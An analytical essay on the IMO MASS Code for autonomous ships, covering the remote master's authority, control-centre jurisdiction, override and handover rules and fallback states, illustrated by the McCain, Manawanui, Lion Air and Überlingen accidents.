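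The manager may also work for a contractor, the separate management company that the Code allows for remote operations. According to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026), the committee decided in May 2024 to keep this arrangement. Regulation 34-1 still applies because it covers "any other person", but paragraph 11.2.3.5 of the Code refers to the Company's safety management system. The contractor's system should supplement the Company's and preserve the level of safety it established. This implies, without stating it, that the contractor's manual should also recognise the master's overriding authority.

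### One centre, several ships

Under paragraph 5.9.4, a control centre that runs several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each, setting out the people and qualifications that the ship's flag administration considers necessary. The same operator could still fill a place in two of these documents. Any overlap should appear in the "MASS ROC Master Plan", the centre's overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Each ship's administration should approve this plan, so a centre with ships under three flags would need three approvals for one roster, and the strictest administration could in effect set the staffing for all the ships.

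Adding a ship later may mean reviewing what the administration approved. Under paragraph 6.4.2, the affected part of the risk assessment should be repeated if a change to the initial assumptions or equipment alters the ship's Concept of Operations, the document that describes how the ship will work. The Code gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship and then receive a second, and says it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is cautious wording for a change that can halve the attention each ship receives. An operator who manages one ship comfortably may also manage two on a quiet night, so the review would have to consider nights when both ships have trouble.

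The centre should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If one is withdrawn, the flag administration that issued it should review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to the centre. This review does not cover certificates from other flags. A centre might therefore lose its approval for a ship registered in Norway because its operators were exhausted, but continue to run a ship registered in Japan with the same operators until the Japanese administration heard about it.

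#### Can one person be master of two ships?

The Code neither permits nor forbids one person to be master of two ships at once. Paragraph 14.2.1.14 limits the number of masters per ship, but no paragraph limits how many ships one person may be master of. Article 94 of the law of the sea convention does not settle the question either.

In 2023 the joint group agreed that a master may be responsible for several autonomous ships at once "under certain conditions", and invited the committees to work out those conditions. Two years later Germany and the co-sponsors pointed out that nobody had discussed the subject in detail and that the draft Code did not cover it. They suggested leaving it until the experience-building phase and keeping to existing manning principles until then. The committee noted the same view in June 2025, and the conditions are still undefined.

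Other provisions make it difficult for one master to command two ships, even without a ban. The master should have the means to intervene, should receive the ship's alerts and should have access to the alert system at all times. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, "including the master", should be able to take control until the emergency is over. If one of the master's two ships has a fire in its engine room while the other meets the tanker in the bay, the master cannot give both ships full attention. A second master could take over the ship in the bay, but should first have enough time to become familiar with it, and the tanker would keep approaching in the meantime.

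Under the alert rules, screens that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship, and staff should be able to transfer a chosen ship's alerts to another desk. This helps a little by moving the work, but the master remains responsible. An administration that approves a double command should therefore require a standby master who already knows both ships. It should also require that both ships have no one aboard, because a master who must be aboard one ship cannot be aboard the other.

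### What a master may delegate

Every master delegates some tasks. On an ordinary ship, the officer of the watch steers around fishing boats at night without waking the master, within limits the master has set. The joint group tried to state the principle in 2024. It said that a master can delegate certain tasks and functions, which it did not list, but not the master's overriding responsibility and authority.

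The committee planned to consider this "potential gap" in December 2024 but ran out of time. A working group discussed it in the autumn of 2025, and the committee decided in May 2026 to leave it out of the Code for now. That decision is defensible, because masters have long managed with standing orders and common sense, and a list drawn up before anyone has much experience of remote command would probably contain the wrong items.

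Paragraph 16.4.1.1 specifically names the master as the person who must approve any change that the navigation system makes to the voyage plan. The omission leaves it unclear whether the remote operator may approve moving a waypoint by half a mile at night while the master sleeps. That looks more like a task than a matter of command, as sailing towards a hurricane would be, but many changes of route fall somewhere between the two. A Company that wants the operator to approve some changes while the master sleeps will have to decide which ones and persuade the flag administration to accept its decision.

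Much of the division of labour also takes place before the master arrives. The master of a conventional ship can quickly rearrange the officers' duties, but an autonomous ship's Concept of Operations should already identify which functions software performs, who or what supervises them and where the supervisors are. The flag administration assesses the ship on that basis. A master who distrusts the system's collision avoidance in crowded water can override it, but can't easily reassign the work to people the centre does not employ.

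This supports the main worry of the legal scholar da Luz in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. He thinks the usual term "responsibility gap" misses the more precise danger of a "capability gap", in which a master may hold operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means of intervention to fulfil it. He reads the Code's provisions on records, software and connectivity as conditions for real command. His reading demands more than the text, which spreads these provisions over several chapters and never makes the master's responsibility depend on them. Under paragraph 14.2.1.10, the master remains responsible even if the screens fail.

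### People in distress

A master at sea has a duty to help people in danger, and no owner may forbid it. SOLAS regulation V/33 imposes this duty directly on the master. Article 98 of the law of the sea convention obliges flag States to require their masters to help, and to go to people in distress as fast as possible when they can reasonably be expected to. At a June 2025 session, the committee noted the view that autonomous ships should not be exempt from regulation V/33. The classification society DNV, quoted by MarineLink, listed among the session's key decisions that ships without a crew should be capable of assisting.

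Under Chapter 21 of the Code, the master should comply with the SOLAS duty, and the ship and its control centre should have a ship-specific plan that enables the master to help. Rescue equipment should be safe to use with no crew present. Survivors should have a way to communicate with the control centre, and accommodation aboard until they reach a place of safety. The master still decides whether to go. Going may require overriding the navigation system, because it normally keeps clear of small craft and would now have to approach one.

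The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) took part in the drafting but still had concerns. According to its *IMO Maritime Safety Committee convenes for 110th session at IMO Headquarters*, it feared that some governments might consider a ship with nobody aboard unable to help, or able to help only to a limited extent. That fear has some basis in the Code's structure, because Chapter 21 is in the part whose chapters a flag administration may agree to waive, depending on how the ship will operate. A waiver would not cancel the treaty duty, but it could result in a ship with no ladder, net or shelter that a survivor could use. The master could then truthfully report that the ship was unable to take anyone aboard.

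Under paragraph 14.2.1.12, the master should be physically present when there is a person on board. A survivor who climbs aboard an empty ship triggers this rule, even though the master may be a thousand miles away. Chapter 21 clearly provides for survivors talking to a control centre, so the drafters cannot have meant a rescue to put the ship in breach, but they wrote no exception. The sensible reading is that the rule covers only people who board as part of the ship's planned operation. An administration should put that in writing before the first rescue, so that a remote master does not have to wonder whether picking someone up breaks a rule.

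### A control centre in another country

If a ship registered in Panama has its control centre in Germany, article 94 still requires Panama to control the ship and its master effectively. Panama's authority over the ship covers the master's workplace when the master is aboard, but not when the master works in an office in Hamburg, on German soil.

Delegations repeatedly raised concerns in the IMO's committees about jurisdiction over remote control centres. One argument in IMO records is that a control centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory, so governments may need to define the scope of the flag State's jurisdiction over it. Another delegation recalled that seafarers had already suffered from complicated jurisdictional arrangements. The Legal Committee, however, found no specific legal obstacle. It supported the ISM Code as a possible model and accepted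 that appropriate arrangements would be needed between the flag State and the State hosting the centre. The joint group then saw no need to take the concerns further.

The ISM model has some merit, because flag States have long used it to certify Companies whose offices are abroad, largely through inspection and the threat of withdrawing a certificate. The Code extends this method to control centres. The flag administration, or an organisation it recognises, should survey the centre and issue a certificate for each ship, and the ship's record should list the centres approved for it. An administration that loses confidence in a centre can remove it from the list without sending anyone there.

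da Luz argues that distance is no legal bar in itself, because the convention requires qualified and effective control and does not make the bridge the source of command. On his account the Code gives flag administrations a common framework for checking whether remote command preserves that control. He adds that a voluntary code cannot simply count as one of the "generally accepted" international regulations to which article 94 refers. A flag State that follows the MASS Code to the letter therefore has a good argument that it has done its duty, but no guarantee.

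Withdrawing a certificate is also slow. It works against a badly run centre but does little in an emergency, when the State where the centre is located has the advantage because its police are nearby. German authorities could evacuate the centre because of a gas leak, seize its computers in a criminal inquiry or order the master to stop work while the ship is in the middle of the Atlantic under Panamanian law. On a conventional ship, the outside authorities that can obstruct a master are mostly those whose waters or ports the ship enters, but remote command adds a State that the ship may never visit. The Code has no provision on what a master should do if that State's orders conflict with the ship's safety, and it does not require the two governments to agree on this in advance.

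## Overriding the system and handing over control

When the master decides to slow the container ship in the bay, the ship slows only once a command from a working control station reaches the engine and nothing else on board countermands it. The MASS Code's rules on override and transfer of control cover this step from decision to movement. Two naval accidents, in 2017 and 2024, show how a crew can lose control of a ship whose steering still works.

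### Who can take control from whom

Paragraph 4.28 of the IMO text defines override as taking over control of functions or systems under autonomous or remote operation. The definition therefore covers disputes between two people as well as between a person and a machine. The operator in the bay overrides the navigation system by cancelling its turn, and an officer on the bridge overrides an operator ashore by taking over the steering.

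The Code's definition of overriding excludes some seizures of control. When an officer steers by hand on the bridge, the steering is neither autonomous nor remote, so an operator ashore who took it away would not be overriding anything under the definition. The definition also does not require a human to take over. Read literally, it includes software that takes the steering away from a remote operator, which matters when a ship has to act against its own control centre.

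Under paragraph 16.5, an override should be possible from every location that can control navigation. The Code does not rank these locations. If the bridge and the control centre both have an override, each could repeatedly take control back from the other. The master's decision settles which of them is right, but the equipment also needs an order of priority. The Company could write one into the Concept of Operations, which should already describe the conditions for transferring control between centres.

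Under paragraph 24.2.7, measures should prevent machinery from starting autonomously or by remote command while an authorised person aboard is operating or servicing it. Even a technician with no rank who is servicing a winch can therefore keep the control centre from starting it, whatever the master has ordered.

### Simple, independent and immediate

An override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to hand over control immediately. A single switch is simpler and faster to use than a menu. Independence matters because the system may have failed when someone needs to override it. If the override is a button on the touch screen of a ship's navigation system, pressing it sends the computer a request to release the rudder, which a frozen computer will not process. A switch that disconnects the computer from the steering gear works whatever state the computer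 is in.

On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the pilots countered an automated system with a control that only interrupted it. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down by swivelling the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. False sensor readings set MCAS off, and the pilots had a switch that raised the nose and temporarily disabled the software. According to Insurance Journal (2018), MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it more than two dozen times before the final dive. Disconnecting the autopilot would not have stopped MCAS, which was separate from it. According to Aerospace America, the override that did not depend on the software was to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and then wind two large wheels by hand.

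Boeing had previously stressed that a procedure pilots train for should have overcome the malfunction. That may be true, but the same false readings had also set off a loud, mistaken stall warning, so the pilots had to diagnose one fault among several. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB criticized Boeing for assuming, from simulator tests that did not reproduce the other alerts, that pilots would react at once.

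Paragraph 16.5 calls for an independent means of override, but not for independent information on when to use it. A radar fault may put false data on the operator's screen as well as in the navigation system. The Code is stricter about fire, where the means of detection should be independent of the means of confirmation. Its navigation chapter has no equivalent, although under paragraph 7.9 the risk assessment should consider events that affect several systems at once. An administration could cite that paragraph to ask for a camera that does not share the radar's electronics.

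Whatever switch an operator ashore uses, the override also depends on the data link.

The design rule in paragraph 16.5 is also easier to waive than the basic requirement that humans be able to intervene. An administration may waive 16.5, as it may the chapter on rescue, but the paragraphs on human oversight apply in all cases. An administration is unlikely to waive the navigation chapter for a ship that navigates itself. If it did, the crew and operators should still be able to override the system, but not necessarily by simple, independent and immediate means.

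### Decisions divided in advance

An override is a poor way to settle questions that could have been settled before departure, so the Code divides navigational decisions between the master and the system.

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting or changing the voyage plan | Master | The system should be unable to use the plan until the master has verified and approved it |
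| Keeping to the route | System | Within preset limits of deviation |
| Avoiding a collision or grounding | System, if the approved design assigns it this task | In time, within safe operating limits, under the collision regulations, and without creating another intolerable risk |
| Leaving the plan because conditions demand it | Master | The system should alert the master |

The division roughly follows the time available to decide, though the Code does not give this as its reason. A master can spend an hour on a plan in port but has only a few minutes to respond to a tanker on a crossing course. If the approved plan lets the container ship stray 500 metres from its line, the system can take it 300 metres off the line to pass behind the tanker without anyone's approval. If fishing boats fill the whole channel and the ship would have to use another, the system should alert the master, who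 then decides.

The system may also draft the plan itself, in which case it should present the draft in a form the master can approve. Approval includes checking that the plan is correct, not just clicking "accept". The Code sets no minimum time for this check, although a computer can produce in seconds a route that takes a careful person an hour to check. The system should also be able to confirm to the master that it has received the plan correctly, which reduces the risk that the ship follows an outdated route while the master monitors the current one.

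The Code does not specify how long the system should wait for an answer to its alert. While it waits, the system can still avoid collisions but cannot adopt a new plan. If it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, it should enter a fallback state.

### What an operator should be able to check

Someone who cannot tell what the system is doing has no sound basis for overriding it. Under paragraph 8.7.1, crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and intervene if required. The phrase "as appropriate" means that nobody has to approve each small rudder correction.

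Paragraph 10.7 applies this to the software, which should provide accurate, timely and unambiguous information and show how far a task has progressed, so that people can verify its behaviour at any time. In the bay, the operator should be able to see that the system has detected the tanker, that it is turning to starboard and how much of the turn remains. If the screen shows only the new heading, the operator can't tell whether the system has missed the fishing boats or has detected them and predicts that it will clear them.

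Remote operators should also know which systems they can control and where control is being exercised at that moment. Both of the naval accidents began with a crew that did not know this.

Paragraph 8.7.2 asks that the people in charge always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No crew could guarantee this, so it is best read as an aim. Measurements of how quickly people take over give reason for caution about how often they can meet it.

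### A handover, step by step

An override takes control away from someone or something, whereas in a planned handover one party gives control and the other accepts it. For example, an operator at the end of a shift may pass control of the container ship to a colleague in a second control centre. The Code sets conditions for this kind of handover but does not prescribe a fixed sequence of steps.

1. **Synchronise.** The two control stations and the ship exchange all the necessary information, such as the ship's position, its approved plan, the traffic around it and any faults.
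2. **Build awareness.** The incoming operator takes the time to understand the situation, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility for the watch.
3. **Confirm.** The incoming operator states that they are ready and the outgoing operator agrees. The Code has no express step of this kind. The nearest provision, in paragraph 10.7, calls for feedback and confirmation from the software "where necessary".
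4. **Switch.** Control passes with no interval in which nobody has it, and without two locations being able to exercise it at once.
5. **Show.** Displays in the centre and aboard the ship clearly indicate which location now has control.

The fourth step is harder over a satellite link than on a bridge. If the first centre releases control before the second takes it, the ship has no controller for a few seconds, and if the second takes control first, the ship has two. The simplest solution is probably for the ship itself to keep the record of who is in control and to switch from the first centre to the second in a single operation. The Code leaves the method to the designer.

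Control and command can also change hands separately. A new master may take over while the same operator stays at the desk, or control may move to another centre under the same master. Paragraph 14.2.1.15 calls for the same preparation by an incoming master as by an incoming operator, so a Company that is changing both should complete two handovers, preferably at different times.

The Code also expects a transfer to be possible when the control centre itself fails. The outgoing operator may then have no power or working screen and be unable to brief anyone. The second centre can take over safely only if it already has the information, so the synchronisation in step 1 has to run continuously rather than start on request.

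An emergency override skips steps 2 and 3. The person who takes control gets it immediately and must work out the situation afterwards, which is acceptable if the ship is about to hit something. An override also lets one party take control without the other's consent, so whoever loses control needs to be told at once.

### USS John S. McCain: the steering moved and the crew did not know

The Code excludes warships and is more recent than both accidents, so its rules apply to them only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because on each ship the machinery worked but the people at the controls misunderstood who or what was in charge of it.

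Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, a sailor shifting control of the propellers between stations unintentionally moved the steering as well, from the helm to a second station on the bridge called the lee helm. The helmsman found that the ship no longer responded and believed the steering had failed. With nobody applying the starboard rudder that had kept it on course, the ship began to turn to port, towards the tanker.

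When the order came to reduce speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller because the two throttles were not linked, and the uneven thrust tightened the turn. An accidental port rudder command from the emergency steering station aft then delayed the recovery. The ships collided at 5.24. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

Nobody had much time to work out what had happened. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the Singaporean inquiry, reports that the ships collided within three minutes of the destroyer's turn. The tanker was still on autopilot. Its master meant to stop the engine, but the engine control did not move to "stop" until 40 seconds after the impact.

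The relevant handover rule is paragraph 18.2.5, under which a transfer should involve no loss of control and everyone should be able to see where control lies. The destroyer did not break the rule against two controllers, because only one station had control of the steering when the helmsman thought the steering had failed. Following that rule was not enough, because the crew did not know which station had control. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

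When the steering seemed to fail, the crew tried to regain control of the rudder but did not press the emergency override button on the control console. According to the NTSB, pressing it would have restored their control of the steering, and they would likely have avoided the collision.

The accident also shows the danger of letting one station take control without the other's agreement. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* lists among the contributing factors the crew's use of "backup manual mode" for steering, which allowed one station alone to transfer control unintentionally. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that this mode removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfers. But an override in the Code's sense has to be one-sided, since a frozen computer or a mistaken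 operator cannot be relied on to agree. A designer can meet both needs by requiring both stations to accept ordinary transfers and reserving one-sided transfers for a separate emergency control that is hard to press by accident and sounds an alarm at the station losing control.

Timing and familiarity also mattered. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the decision to move thrust control in a congested waterway among the failures. Under paragraph 8.6.1 of the Code, the Concept of Operations should set criteria for changing between modes of operation, and distance to the nearest ship is an obvious one. Several of the sailors on watch had come from another warship whose steering controls were "significantly different", according to the Singaporean findings quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The Code addresses this problem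 by recommending that operators be fully familiar with a ship before they take a watch, which will be harder in a control centre where the same operator runs ships from three builders.

### HMNZS Manawanui: the autopilot that nobody switched off

The crew of the New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui thought they had control when the ship was on autopilot. On 5 October 2024 the ship was mapping the seabed close to a reef off Upolu, Samoa, steering with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. The thruster controls on the bridge worked only when the ship was under manual control, or "in hand". The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the bridge recorder.

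| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship returns to autopilot, heading towards the reef |
| 18:13:36 | Two officers discuss drills for machinery breakdowns |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters hold the heading |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart sounds, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:16:43 | The officer sets the thrusters astern and raises the power to 80% |
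| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge and hears that the ship is on full astern and not stopping |
| 18:17:59 | The ship runs aground at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control of the propulsion |

A control that only partly works can be worse than one that does nothing. The officer had a little over three minutes between the first failed turn and the reef. He used them to apply more power, and the ship sped up from about 6 knots. The recorder shows the thrusters still pushing ahead at full power, so they apparently received the demand for power but not the order to swivel.

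All 75 people aboard got off the ship, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). The ship caught fire, capsized and sank. The court found no evidence of power loss or steering failure. It attributed the grounding to the ship's heading, to the crew's loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and to the mistaken belief that the thrusters had failed. The crew would still have saved the ship if they had followed the instruction card for a thruster failure in time, because its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual.

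The confusion may have arisen partly because the ship changed modes so often. According to the court's reading of the recorder, it went from autopilot to manual and back twice in about nine minutes, as it turned at the end of each survey line. Someone who makes the same change every few minutes can easily forget which mode the ship is in. The captain then arrived with 39 seconds left and was given a confident but wrong diagnosis, and nobody mentioned the autopilot when reporting to her.

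The provisions most relevant to this accident are the override rule in paragraph 16.5 and the recommendation in paragraph 10.7 that operators can verify what a system is doing. The ship had an override, and it worked promptly once the crew used it. Whether it was simple to operate is more debatable. Most people would first try to take over by moving the thruster controls, but on this ship that did not disengage the autopilot. In most cars, by contrast, pressing the brake switches off the cruise control.

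A designer could make the ship behave like the car, so that a firm push on the controls disconnects the autopilot. But an accidental knock would also disconnect it, and the crew might then believe the autopilot was steering when nothing was, which is close to what happened on the destroyer. An audible warning at every change of mode would reduce both risks, as long as it doesn't sound so often that people stop noticing it. Nobody on the Manawanui remarked on the chart alarm for more than two minutes before the ship struck.

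The Code's rules on voyage plans would also have helped. The court found that no navigation plan for the survey had been loaded into the ship's electronic chart system. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should continuously compare the ship's progress with a plan the master has approved, so the missing plan would have been noticed before the ship approached the reef.

Training is the remaining safeguard. Under the Code, remote operators should take part in validating the systems before certification, and the test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs as well as faults. Both naval crews believed the controls had failed, when they should have asked which station or system had control. An administration could therefore include a test in which the examiner leaves the autopilot on, or moves the steering to another station, without telling the operator, and times how long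 the operator takes to find out.

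## When the ship must act without its control centre or against it

A remote master can override the ship's systems only while the data link works. If the link fails, or intruders take over the control centre, the ship has to carry on under its own systems. For both cases, the MASS Code has people choose the ship's behaviour in advance. Aviation went further after a mid-air collision in 2002, and now ranks a machine's instruction above a controller's, even when the controller is still on the radio.

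### From normal operation to the contingency plan

Every autonomous ship should have an operational envelope, which the IMO text defines as the description of the ship's capabilities and limitations. It covers the waters where the ship may operate, the weather and traffic it can handle, and the connection it needs. One limit might be a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. Each of the ship's systems also has its own limits, called its operational design domain. For example, a camera may work only in daylight, while the ship can operate at night because it has radar.

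A ship inside its envelope is in normal operation. If one system exceeds its own limits but the ship as a whole stays within the envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and can carry on. If the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined beforehand and which should not itself create an intolerable risk. If no fallback state covers the problem, a contingency plan should take effect. Under the Code, a ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an "unsafe state".

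The terms "fallback state" and "degraded state" overlap in paragraph 9.6.2, which uses "fallback state" for any system that keeps running at reduced performance after a failure. Under paragraph 8.3.3, that would often be only a degraded state. The difference matters because a fallback state has its own procedure for entering it, staying in it safely and recovering from it, which designers should be able to test before the ship needs it.

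### A lost connection in a busy strait

Suppose the container ship enters a busy strait with nobody aboard and its master ashore. It has two satellite links. The Code allows connection requirements to vary with the phase of the voyage, and the ship's envelope requires a connection in the strait but not in mid-ocean.

The first link fails. A single failure should leave the connection at full capacity, so the ship is only in a degraded state, and the centre receives an alert that the ship has lost its backup. Heavy rain then weakens the second link. Following priorities set in advance, the ship stops sending camera pictures so that commands and alarms can still get through.

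When the second link fails too, nothing aboard can at first distinguish a five-second dropout from an hour-long one. The Code recommends monitoring the connection against stated requirements but gives no time limit, so the designer has to choose one. If the limit is five seconds, the ship may slow down in front of other traffic at every brief interruption. If it is five minutes, a ship at 15 knots will travel more than a nautical mile before it reacts.

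If the limit is 30 seconds, a ship that loses its links for that long enters the fallback state approved for this part of the strait. It slows down, keeps to its lane, continues to avoid other ships and heads for a waiting area beyond the strait. It should be able to notify its operators, but the message would need the links that have just failed, so they have to infer from the loss of contact that the ship has entered the fallback state. If they know in advance which fallback state applies there, they can telephone the strait's traffic service and explain what the ship is about to do.

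If the engine now overheats, the ship can't reach the waiting area and switches to its contingency plan. Under that plan, it might broadcast a warning, drop anchor at the edge of the lane and wait for a tug that the centre has called.

### Four ways to wait

The ship in the strait keeps moving, although many people would expect a machine in trouble to stop. As a fallback, the ship could also stop, hold its position or anchor.

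| Fallback | What it needs | Where it suits | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Enough room to slow down | Open water with little traffic | In a traffic lane, or upwind of a reef, because the ship drifts and hardly answers its rudder |
| Holding position | Suitable thrusters, power and an accurate position | A waiting area away from traffic | In a strong current, or when power is failing |
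| Anchoring | Shallow water and a seabed that holds the anchor | A sheltered anchorage | In deep water, above cables or in a traffic lane |
| Continuing | Working sensors, steering and collision avoidance | Mid-ocean, or a clear lane | Towards a port or narrow channel, or with failing sensors |

None of these is safe everywhere, and the Code does not rank them. It recommends that the anchor work autonomously or remotely during a fallback, and that the machinery tolerate a lost connection. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The record attached to its safety certificate should then give the order in which they apply and any differences between phases of the voyage. For the container ship, the order in the strait might be to continue and then anchor, while in mid-ocean it might be to stop and drift.

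In August 2025 a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels drifting off California for almost an hour during a test, according to a Reuters report carried by MarineLink. The outage stopped all the vessels at once, and commercial ships that share a network could fail together in the same way. The risk assessment the Code recommends covers only one ship and its control centres. A waiting area that is safe for one ship may be unsafe for fifteen that arrive within the same half-hour. Administrations that approve ships for the same strait would need to compare their fallback plans, but the Code does not ask them to.

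### When the control centre is compromised

Suppose instead that the link works, but intruders control the centre's computers and order the ship to turn towards the shore. The ship would be safer without the link, and paragraph 12.4.3 provides for cutting it deliberately.

1. The ship and its centre should have means of detecting a security breach early.
2. A separate mechanism should safely isolate and shut down communications and control.
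3. The ship should enter a fallback state until it has secure communications with a secure centre. Alternatively, another location may take control, such as a second centre or the ship itself.
4. Communication with the first centre should resume only after someone has validated its security.

The ship security plan, a document that the binding security rules already require, should state where control will go and how communication will resume.

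During the isolation, the ship's systems reject every command from the centre, including genuine ones from the master. The master is still responsible for the ship, but this procedure deliberately removes their means to intervene. If a second centre takes control, the security plan can name a master there to take command as well. If the ship instead waits in a fallback state, the first master remains responsible for a ship they cannot control, and the Code does not resolve this problem.

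#### Who decides, and what a false alarm costs

The Code does not specify who decides whether a centre is compromised, and every candidate has a weakness. The ship's software can reject unauthenticated messages, but an intruder using a stolen password at a genuine desk sends messages that pass the check. The centre's staff may notice the intrusion first, unless the intruder is one of them or is deceiving them. The master may be in the same room, looking at the same falsified screens. The Company's security staff, or people at a second centre, are more independent but will probably find out later.

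A reasonable arrangement would let any of them start the isolation but allow only someone outside the centre to end it. This would prevent an intruder in the centre from ending the isolation and regaining control of the ship. However, it would also make isolation easy to trigger by mistake.

A false alarm in mid-ocean may delay a ship by a few hours, but in the strait it cuts the ship off from the people who could help just as the ship enters a fallback state. The binding security rules put safety ahead of security when the two conflict, but a master who is sure the alarm is false has no channel for applying them. If the centre runs ten ships, one false alarm may isolate all ten. An attacker who can't steer a ship might also stop it by faking the signs of a break-in.

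A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but would also miss more real intrusions. A better remedy is a second centre that already has the ship's data and can take over within minutes, so that even a false alarm leaves the ship unsupervised only briefly. Where possible, the Company should avoid sharing passwords, software suppliers or staff between the two centres, because the same intruder may otherwise control both.

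### Überlingen: two crews, two instructions

Aviation has had to settle what a crew should do when a machine and a remote human give opposite instructions and both are still working. The machine is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of ground controllers. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and visual instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

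On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Air traffic control in Zurich was handling both. The German accident inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
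|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | Neither TCAS nor the controller has given the crew an instruction |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts down as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain obeys within seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | The aircraft is descending |
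| 21:35:10 | The aircraft is descending | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The aircraft is descending | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | The aircraft is descending |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. Three seconds after TCAS first instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the instruction. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot spoke up again eight seconds before the impact. He was right, as the mates on El Faro were, but his superiors did not act on what he said either.

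The controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested. The radar system was in a fallback mode for maintenance, without its visual collision alert, and he did not know the alert was missing. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone. A fallback mode can therefore create a new danger if the people who depend on the system don't know which functions are off.

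According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft should also have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS. The crews died because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, much as the container ship in the bay may have an accident if it half turns and half slows. TCAS could not correct the mistake because it can reverse an advisory only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together.

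### The priority rule

The rule that would have saved them already existed in part. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had issued training objectives under which a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow the TCAS advisory. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this in a letter after the collision. But its operating procedures still left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. One passage ranked visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

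A similar case had occurred before Überlingen, in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory. Some people aboard were injured. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. ICAO then strengthened its procedures, and the changes took effect in 2003.

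The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the full rule, which is now part of British law. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", and in the meantime is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others the manoeuvre affects. The pilot then returns to the controller's last instruction, and the controller resumes responsibility after acknowledging this. Under the procedures of ICAO (2003), warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS.

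One reason to trust the device is that it has better information during those seconds. According to a safety notice quoted by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. At Überlingen, the Zurich screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 21:35:12, fifteen seconds after it began. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but considered that they have no better basis for it than what TCAS provides. This claim is stronger than any in the maritime rules about a navigation system, and it is convincing only because TCAS has such a narrow task.

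TCAS gives climb and descent instructions that last less than a minute, and coordinates them with the other aircraft. It does not choose a route or assess the weather. Crews have about five seconds to respond, which leaves no time to consult anyone. A pilot still has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre, and can refuse if it would endanger the aircraft.

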